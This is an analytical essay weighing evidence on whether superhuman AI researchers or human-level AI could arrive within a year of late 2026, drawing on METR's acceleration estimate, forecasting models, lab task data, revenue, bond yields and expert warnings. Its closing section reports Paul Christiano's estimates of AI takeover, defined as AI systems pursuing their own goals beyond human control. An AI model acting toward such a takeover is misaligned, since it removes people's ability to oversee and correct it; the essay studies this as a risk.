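| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
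| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method is the most informative about the one-year claim because it assumes no further acceleration. It uses the recent rate of progress to estimate when AI would have enough research taste for a SAR. The two dates differ because one of them allows for uncertainty in the model's settings. The forecast of a SAR in 2027 doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop, but it does depend on the group's view of how far AI's taste is from that of the best researchers, which no public test measures well.

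In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software improvements can keep accelerating progress without more chips. That condition is the main point in dispute, so the result is of little use to anyone who doubts it.

The full model simulates many futures under different assumptions. Before METR's report, even the version with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and half of those reached a SAR by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speed-up in most of the runs had been growing even more steeply than that.

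METR's estimate is a rough guess, and selecting only the runs that match 1.7 gives it too much weight. The model also gave what actually happened less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong, in which case the selected runs are a poor basis for forecasting 2027. The group looked for explanations of the miss but reached no strong conclusions.

In the middle surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That fits poorly with what METR found: it rejected every evaluation that public models designed, and AI at Anthropic still mainly assisted people. Anthropic's internal models are stronger than the public ones, so this doesn't refute the runs, but it is a good reason to distrust the February date.

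The contributors' overall forecasts are later than that. They all expect a SAR in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The end of 2027 was almost fourteen months away at the time, so "likely in 2027" is a slightly weaker claim than "likely within a year".

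The methods aren't independent, since most of them draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's accounts of its own research.

The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Lifland and colleagues edited the post within hours without changing the summary forecasts. The replies have mostly questioned the evidence used in the models. One critic quoted by Mother Jones said that METR's report "is missing too much", and Naam argues that such forecasts overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks.

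### How the group's dates moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then. METR's report contradicts that assumption, so the November update partly restores a view the group had abandoned eleven months earlier.

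The table shows each contributor's median date, by which he thought the milestone had an even chance of arriving. The first three rows concern the Automated Coder, which replaces a lab's programmers but not its researchers.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
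| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues were responding mainly to time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. No new measurement of horizons could have confirmed that change, because it was a judgement about what an Automated Coder would need.

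By August the group preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that the speed-up was already 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. His evidence included surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that their speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, the surveys imply a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

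The August update also gave forecasts based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods produced similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, Lifland moved his median for a SAR from about 2030 to 2027 because of one report. In August he had given only a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. With a range that wide, neither his old median nor his new one is a precise prediction.

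The group also compares events with its scenario *AI 2027*. It thought the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario in April, and 70% to 90% as fast in August. Those figures covered many things, including benchmark scores and data centre construction. In November it compared only how much AI speeds up research, and found this was five months ahead of the scenario. The group had earlier graded that speed-up at only 17% of what the scenario predicted, which put it among the measures furthest behind. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within a year or the two estimates measured different things, and probably both are true.

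### Other forecasters

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had earlier thought AI was having a much smaller effect. The August update cites his private estimate that AI multiplied research labour by 1.7. METR found that AI sped up overall progress by about that factor, which on Cotra's reasoning implies a labour gain several times larger. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and calls METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Forecaster Nikola Jurkovic's median for superintelligence is early 2028. Both forecasts are compatible with a SAR in 2027 if a SAR comes before superintelligence.

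Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports a similar figure from Christiano. A one-in-three chance is alarming, but it still means superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year.

Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast because he already believed the labs' claims about their own speed. He gives a SAR in 2027 a little less than an even chance. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He points out that a small difference in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way, which the worked example supports. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is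 smaller than it looks, since probabilities of 45% and 55% would lead to nearly the same decisions.

### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

The feedback loop can weaken because of diminishing returns, as each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Suppose a lab takes six months to double the efficiency of its software, and the better software then does twice as much research in the same time. If the next doubling takes 1.6 times as much work, it arrives in 6 × 1.6 / 2 = 4.8 months, and the one after that in 3.8, so progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 7.5 months and the third 9.4, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

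A shortage of computing power for experiments makes the loop weaker still. With a fixed supply and Cotra's square root, twice as much labour produces only 1.4 times as much research. In the example where work grows by a factor of 1.6, the second doubling then takes 6.8 months and the third 7.7, so the loop slows down instead of speeding up. Labs keep buying chips, which helps, but factories and budgets limit how fast they can do so.

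The counterargument is that AI labour may grow fast enough to make up for both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, its effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human effort. A factor of roughly 2.5 comes from more computing power for running models, and a factor of 10 from running them more efficiently. Even if research output grows only with the square root of effort, it would grow fivefold a year, so ideas would have to become five times harder to find every year to cancel that growth. However, the estimate assumes that the trends of early 2025 continue, and the efficiency gains depend on the same research that might slow down.

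Nobody knows how much experiments limit progress. The AI Futures Project's model includes an estimate of how many times faster research would go with unlimited programming labour, with a 90% range of 2 to 201. At 2, automated coding could at most double the speed of research, while at 201 there would be hardly any limit. Outsiders can't use METR's analysis of bottlenecks to narrow the range because it is redacted.

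Training time also slows the loop, because a lab has to train a new model before it can benefit from most software improvements. The group added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

### Choosing what to study

AI might run experiments easily and still be bad at deciding which ones are worth running. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who says his colleagues have found promising directions because people can give Claude ten ideas and see which ones work. Testing many ideas can partly replace good judgement, but it uses up computing power. A lab that can run only a few experiments needs better judgement because it can't test ten ideas each time.

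Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, addresses a related objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measurements that an AI can't game. He replies that AI research already has good measurements. A lab can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods developed for one task also tend to work on others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for writing and images too.

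Wu also doubts that AI can produce the data it would need. Patel cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, which doesn't require experts in other fields. This is useful evidence that AI could automate the work of improving data, though the study covers only public datasets and one stage of training.

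Patel's answer is more convincing about improving a known method than about choosing the next one. Researchers can confirm by measurement that reasoning models work, but someone first had to think they were worth trying. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and says current AIs are still worse than people at almost everything. So someone can reject the usual objections to recursive self-improvement without believing that it will produce human-level AI within a year.

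### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The most basic objection is that AI may not have caused the acceleration, because Anthropic may only have been catching up. nostalgebraist (2024) makes this argument in a November 2026 addition to the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, comparing the labs one at a time. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, and nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup, so it may not explain Anthropic's either.

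If that is right, the excess in the worked example is close to zero and the calculation gives no date. Rodriguez reports some evidence against it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether Anthropic had merely been catching up. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. Shlegeris also points out that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the index. METR's estimate of AI's share therefore deserves some weight, but readers who can't see that evidence should allow for a much smaller share.

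In September 2026, two months before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues had found that the feedback loops in AI research weren't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Their finding and METR's can both be true, because a loop can speed research up a good deal without being able to keep accelerating it. Suppose every gain in a lab's pace leads, through better AI, to a further gain 0.8 times as large. From a starting pace of 1, a new training method that adds 0.18 then leads to further gains of 0.14, 0.12, and so on, for a total of 0.9. The lab ends up working 1.9 times as fast, with 80% of the gain due to AI. Both figures match METR's exactly. If each further gain were instead 1.1 times as large, the pace would rise without limit, but for a while outsiders might not be able to tell the difference.

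METR found signs that AI's share and some growth rates were still rising. This is evidence against the feedback loop already weakening, but it doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

A second measurement could help to settle this. If AI's part of the speed-up stays at 1.7, the loop has probably levelled off, whereas if the excess over 1 doubles every five months, AI's part would reach 2.4 by April 2027. But METR's 95% interval for the total pace ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes both numbers. Another study of the same precision in April might not distinguish them, so METR would need better data or a longer wait.

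## Signs in ordinary work, the economy and financial markets

METR can repeat its measurement only if Anthropic gives it access again, but employers, customers and investors produce data that no lab can redact. If human-level AI were a year away, some of that data should already look unusual.

How unusual work and the economy would look a year beforehand depends on the milestone. A year before a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the main sign might be AI doing one company's real research tasks well. AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense has to be on sale and cover every office job. A year before that, weaker versions should already be doing large parts of many jobs, and the companies selling them should be earning enormous sums. Bond prices could move before either of these signs appears, because they depend on what investors expect.

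### AI on real tasks at OpenAI and Google

The best data on how well AI does everyday work come from inside the labs. OpenAI has published how often its coding agents succeed at tasks its researchers actually give them, and Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The technology writer Ramez Naam uses both in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do.

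Naam starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasters extend that trend to newer models with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which about five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. Naam then estimates the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time in real use, and gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests or from faulty tools.

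The extrapolated horizons are 41 times as long as Google's real one and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, so the charts imply roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100. METR had expected some gap, because experts may be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers it timed. Even the full tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

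If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of only about 20 months, or five doublings. Naam therefore puts more weight on the growth rate than on the size of the gap. He finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted, so the gap is widening.

OpenAI's November update gives success rates for two ranges of task length. A METR-style curve fitted to these rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a rough estimate of the time horizons.

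| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they are well below two hours, where the data begin, though the October figure agrees with Naam's.

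His claim about slow growth therefore depends on the success rate he chose. At 50%, even the gap in level looks ordinary, because METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview is about seven times OpenAI's real figure, which is within the tenfold difference METR expected. But 80% is the more relevant rate for replacing researchers, since an AI that fails at half of a project can't be left to do it alone.

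The agents' success rates also varied widely by type of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 69% of communication tasks, but only 43% of research infrastructure tasks and 25% of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

OpenAI's researchers still supplied nearly all the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers working on the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself, but it worked well only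 after Codex suggested a change.

### Harder tasks and newer models

Defenders of the short forecasts reply that researchers hand over harder work as models improve. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, so the overall success rate is 50%. A better model succeeds at 90% and 35%, but researchers trust it more, so 80% of the tasks they delegate are now hard. The overall rate falls to 46%, even though the model has improved at both kinds of task.

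OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which could make its models' improvement look smaller than it is. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Changes in delegation can also make improvement look larger, for example if researchers learn which requests are likely to work, and in November the company warned that such changes might explain some of the improvement. Separating improvement in the models from changes in delegation would require giving each new model the same set of real tasks.

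The other common reply is that the best models were missing from the data. This was a fair point in September, when OpenAI's data on success rates ended in July. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending on agents had climbed steeply from late July, and guessed that this was when staff first got the model later released as Astra. The November update runs to October, so the reply is now much weaker against OpenAI's figures. It still applies to Anthropic, which hasn't released its strongest models or published comparable data. Naam calls Anthropic's silence irresponsible, and without such data nobody can extend his argument to Anthropic, where METR found the doubling.

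Another, less discussed weakness is that there is no human score to compare with the 46%. A new colleague given the same one-line requests, and unable to ask what they meant, would also fail at some of them. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In a separate survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. Those answers concern AI as an assistant, so they are only weak evidence that a SAR is near, but they make it hard to conclude from a nine-minute or 16-minute horizon that AI contributes little.

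The pace of model improvement at these labs counts more against the one-year claim. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November update, reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that the industry has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's pace is therefore 17% faster than the industry's, while METR's figure for Anthropic is 90%. The first finding on AI research in Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's speed-up to higher spending and other inputs. If AI were about to take over research everywhere, three leading labs that all use it heavily should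 show more similar results.

### Adoption, revenue and output

Outside the labs, AI is spreading at the pace of an ordinary business technology. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, half of all firms will use AI after another 56 months. If instead the odds of a firm using AI keep growing at the same percentage rate, it will take about 40 months.

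The number of firms using AI is weak evidence about capability. It gives a bakery the same weight as a bank, and a firm that tidies up its emails with AI the same weight as one that has handed over its accounts. Firms can also take years to adopt something that already works, so adoption statistics lag behind what AI can do. Benchmark scores may have the opposite problem and overstate how much useful work AI can do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate automation, and gives the example of GDPval, an expensive OpenAI test that hundreds of experts built from realistic job tasks.

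Revenue responds faster, because a customer can switch to a better model in an afternoon. Clubic reported in May that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Press reports early that month put Anthropic's annualised revenue close to $45 billion, and a Reuters source said it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Those two figures imply growth of about fivefold a year, which is extraordinary but much slower than the first-quarter rate.

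OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Sherwood News and The Business Times reported that its annualised revenue was above $20 billion in 2025 and above $40 billion by mid-August 2026, which is roughly threefold growth a year. In late September, Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. A 75% rise in under seven weeks would be faster than Anthropic's growth in the first quarter, so the August and September figures may have counted different things. Companies preparing to sell shares also have a reason to let high figures become public.

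It is therefore uncertain whether growth slowed in the autumn, although some well-informed people assumed it had. Zvi Mowshowitz's list of topics from Dwarkesh Patel's November interview with Paul Christiano includes why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that progress had doubled. One possible explanation is a shortage of chips. Amodei had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year, and a company that has run out of computing power can't sell more of it, however good its models are. A lab might also keep its best model for its own research, which would slow revenue growth just as a SAR drew near.

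According to these reports, the two companies together took in between $105 billion and $135 billion a year, still only about 0.1% of world output. Another fivefold rise would bring that to about half a percent. Customers may pay only a fraction of what the work is worth to them, but revenue this small is still far below what one would expect a year before a product that outperforms nearly every office worker.

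Output should be the most informative of the three measures. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Those numbers also bear on Kwa's argument about Anthropic's code. In the formula he used, turning 2.8 times as much code into 1.3 times as much output, measured by releases, requires an exponent of about a quarter. Eight times as much code, the rise Anthropic reported, would then produce 1.7 times as much research. This matches METR's estimate of AI's effect, but partly by luck, since the 2.8 comes from the top of a range (a 180% increase) and a research lab isn't a software publisher. If output is measured by users instead of releases, the exponent is close to zero.

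| Indicator | Latest reading | Rough lag behind capability |
|---|---|---|
| Agent spending by OpenAI's researchers | Median up fourfold from August to October 2026 | Weeks |
| Labs' revenue | Growing perhaps three- to fivefold a year | Months, if chips are available |
| Software releases | Up 30% | Up to a year or more |
| Share of US firms using AI | 22% | Years |

The lags are judgements, but the order is fairly reliable. An outsider who wants twelve months' notice can therefore use only the first two rows, and the first is available only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

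### Why interest rates should rise

Investors can react before any of this happens. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors took transformative AI seriously, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be higher. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) summarises the argument: people who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract their money. People who fear they may not be alive in future also have less reason to save, which pushes rates up too.

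A standard formula makes the first half precise:

real rate = impatience + s × expected growth

Impatience is the return people would want for waiting to spend even if their incomes stayed flat, and s is how strongly rates respond to growth. If impatience is 1% and s is 1, rates move one for one with growth, so the real rate is 3% when the economy is expected to grow 2% a year. If investors then see a 20% chance that AI raises growth to 30%, expected growth is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6%, and the real rate is 8.6%.

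That figure is too high for a long-term bond. A bond's payment is worth little to its owner in a world that has become fabulously rich, so the price depends mostly on the worlds where the boom never comes. For a ten-year bond that pays one unit, with a chance p of 30% growth throughout the decade, the price is

price = [p / 1.3^10 + (1 − p) / 1.02^10] / 1.01^10

and the yield follows from the price.

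| Chance of a boom | Rate from average growth | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| 14% | 6.9% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 17.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the boom with a 20% chance of extinction during the decade gives a yield of 5.3%, almost the same as for the boom. An observer could therefore tell from bond yields that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

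Even a modest rise in investors' expectations of human-level AI would be hard to miss in bond yields. If bond investors had raised from 5% to 14% their probability that it was a year away, as a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 justifies, the ten-year real yield would have risen by nearly a percentage point. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the absence of such rates as evidence that investors gave transformative AI little chance. It also argued that expectations of AGI would lower the share prices of companies AGI could replace and raise those of its suppliers. Share prices are a poorer guide, because a chip maker's shares would also soar in an ordinary investment boom.

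Interest rates won't necessarily rise. Chow and his co-authors acknowledge that uncertainty can push them down, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more as a precaution.

### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi tested the idea by comparing US government bond yields before and after 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. If the simple version of the argument is right, an impressive new model should push yields up.

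Bond yields fell around the releases by an average of more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so the cause wasn't just lower expected inflation. The decline often began before the release, perhaps because outside experts already had access. To check that the result wasn't chance, the two economists compared the real dates with randomly chosen ones in the same year and repeated the analysis with up to three releases left out. They also compared the movements with those around central bank meetings and other scheduled news.

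They then classed a release as good news about AI progress if forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier around that time, and as bad news if the forecasters moved it later. The falls came mostly around the good-news releases. Investors in one of the world's most heavily traded markets were apparently reacting to AI, but in the opposite direction from what the argument predicts.

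The average release lowered yields by about 0.1 percentage points. In the economists' simplest model, which assumes that rates move two points for every point of growth, this means that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points. Alternatively, they lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Both readings are odd, since yields fell when progress looked faster than expected.

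Other explanations fit better. AI gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income in safe bonds. Households that own few shares may expect AI to hurt them, and save more. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Any of these could lower yields while investors grow more optimistic about AI. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* similarly suggests that AI may increase demand for safe assets for some years, even if it raises growth later. PIMCO sells bond funds, so its opinion that AI is good for bonds deserves some caution.

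Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates the result further. It found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. An average over both kinds of release would therefore hide part of the reaction. One possible reason for the difference is that open models spread the gains more widely, so more people expect to be richer.

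Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same study. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" when the study's first version, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, appeared. The July 2026 version concludes that investors may well take the possibility seriously. The falls in yield support the claim that investors were paying attention, but not that they expected growth of 30%, which would have raised yields by whole percentage points.

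### After 5 November 2026

METR's report was a better test of how markets react than most model releases, since it directly concerned the speed of progress. But Andrews and Farboodi's data end eleven months before it, and there is very little other evidence of the market reaction. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his Thanksgiving newsletter that while he was on holiday "the market dropped so much" that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He gave no figures, dates or cause, and his remark does not confirm that the events happened as he described. If the fall did concern Nvidia's leadership, it had little to do with METR. A fall in share prices also would not show what happened to real yields.

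Even with complete data, a small reaction to a single report would be uncertain. Suppose real yields normally move by 30 basis points in either direction over six weeks. Averaging over 30 separate releases reduces that noise to about 5.5 basis points, so a 10-point effect can stand out, but after a single report it would be indistinguishable from normal movement. A move from 5% to 14% would imply a rise of 90 basis points, which would be visible after just one report, though analysts would still have to rule out news about government borrowing or inflation policy.

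### Would quiet markets count against the claim?

If real yields don't jump, how strongly that counts against human-level AI being a year away depends on how many investors have studied the evidence and can act on it. Suppose many have, and that real yields would jump in 60% of final years before human-level AI and in 5% of other years. An initial 5% probability that human-level AI is a year away would then fall to about 2% without a jump and rise to 39% with one. If few investors had studied the evidence, yields might jump in only 10% of final years, and still in 5% of other years. The initial probability would then barely change without a jump and would rise only to about 10% with one.

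There is some reason to think that investors pay attention to evidence about AI. Anyone convinced that real rates will rise by several points can make a lot of money by betting against long-term bonds, and the bond study found reactions to much smaller news than METR's. But the bet is less attractive because winnings are useless after extinction and worth less in a world of abundance, and an investor who is right about AI but a year early may go bankrupt before rates rise. Much of METR's evidence was also redacted, so analysts could not have checked it.

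The second case is closer to the truth for a SAR. Quiet bond markets should lower the probability slightly, perhaps from 5% to 4%, because even investors who know a lot about AI can't see what one lab's unreleased models can do. This limitation matters much less for AGI sold as a product, because customers would already be using its forerunners. Only 22% of firms use AI in some form, and all the new code hasn't led to more downloads. Together, these facts are strong evidence that such a product is more than a year away.

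## Insiders' warnings, expert surveys and their track records

A lab's employees and directors can see unreleased models that bond traders can't. In autumn 2026, several of these insiders, and some people who had left the industry, warned publicly that very powerful AI was close.

A warning is strong evidence if the speaker would rarely give it when it was false. This is more likely if the speaker knows something outsiders don't, loses something by speaking, and has been right about similar things before. Suppose the head of an AI company would have an 80% chance of calling human-level AI imminent if it were a year away, but a 50% chance if it were not, because the message attracts investors and staff. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises a 5% probability to only 8%. A cautious scientist might have a 30% chance of making the same statement if it were true and a 3% chance if it were not.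 That ratio of 10 raises 5% to 34%, even though the scientist would usually stay silent in either case.

Few people meet all of these conditions. Most people with access to the newest models work for companies that benefit from excitement about AI, and they lose that access if they leave to speak freely.

### What the warnings were about

Journalists often conflated forecasts of when human-level AI will exist, how likely AI is to take over, and how long politicians have to pass laws.

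| Speaker (2026) | Subject | Timing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, September | Time left for Congress to act | "Maybe a year" | None given |
| Demis Hassabis, October | Human-level AI | Two to three years | None given |
| Alexandr Wang, November | Superintelligence | "Arriving", with no date | None given |
| Paul Christiano, November | Superintelligence | Within one year | One in three, if labs don't slow down |
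| Paul Christiano, November | AI takeover | Within one year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Paul Christiano, November | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |

Only Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gave a date for human-level AI. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile from the Wall Street Journal, reports that he expects AGI in two to three years and defines it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. The "2028 or 2029" in some reports comes from adding those years to the date of the interview. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), he proposes testing whether an AI given only what people knew in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. That standard is much harder to meet than the one for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so his date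 is compatible with a SAR in 2027.

Hassabis has shortened his forecast quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that in December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. Ten months later, his estimate had fallen by three to seven years. But in April he still listed basic gaps, including continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning. He has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount his tone, though not necessarily his dates.

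Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, briefed members of Congress in September. He said they had "maybe a year" to act and not much longer, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). About superintelligence, he said only that many researchers now expect it in a few years. The two answers are compatible, because if superintelligence were three years away and safeguards took two years to pass and put into effect, Congress would have one year left to start. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* joined the answers into one quotation, which made "maybe a year" look like his forecast for superintelligence.

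On 22 November, Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote that AI models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He was reacting to the claim, not yet confirmed by outside mathematicians, that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. He argued that AI research requires much less intelligence than such a proof, and that models still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

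This argument doesn't imply a date, because if intelligence is no longer the obstacle, the time to full automation depends on how quickly labs can supply the know-how and run the experiments. More intelligent models may not speed that up much. Wang's evidence was also public and came from a competitor. In a follow-up quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said leaders of other labs had already said much of the same. His post therefore adds very little to what outsiders could already know.

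### Paul Christiano's one in three

Christiano's forecast deserves more attention because he knows the subject unusually well and gave probabilities. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but he made the forecast only on his own behalf.

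In an interview published on 16 November, Paul Christiano said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" on the current path if labs don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel's summary of the forecast describes superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government", which refers to what such an AI could do. Christiano put the risk that AI actually takes over within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

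In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By his definition, as given by Christiano and Wiblin, a takeover means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that a person who tried to stop them would have no more success than against the US military. He thinks the chance would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He stressed that he has no quantitative model or reference class for these numbers.

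His figures are at least roughly consistent. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence, multiplied by a 50% chance of takeover if it arrives, gives about a 17% risk of takeover within a year at full speed. That agrees with his remark to Patel that the risk would then be significantly above 10%.

His one-in-three forecast is for superintelligence, which he describes as much better than people at almost everything. AI that matches people must be at least as likely to exist by the same date, so someone who accepts his forecast should think that, without a slowdown, the probability of human-level AI within a year is at least a third, and perhaps more than half.

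Two recent developments changed his mind. One was AI's skill at research in mathematics and computer science. In October, AI produced a surge of mathematical results that he thinks exceeded the previous decade's progress, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asks what would happen if machine learning research sped up as much. Labs are putting far more money and effort into automating it, and it resembles mathematics in many ways, though he accepts that it is messier and depends more on computing power. The comparison is weakest on computing power, since a computer can check a proof with little of it, while testing an idea for training a large model can take a large experiment.

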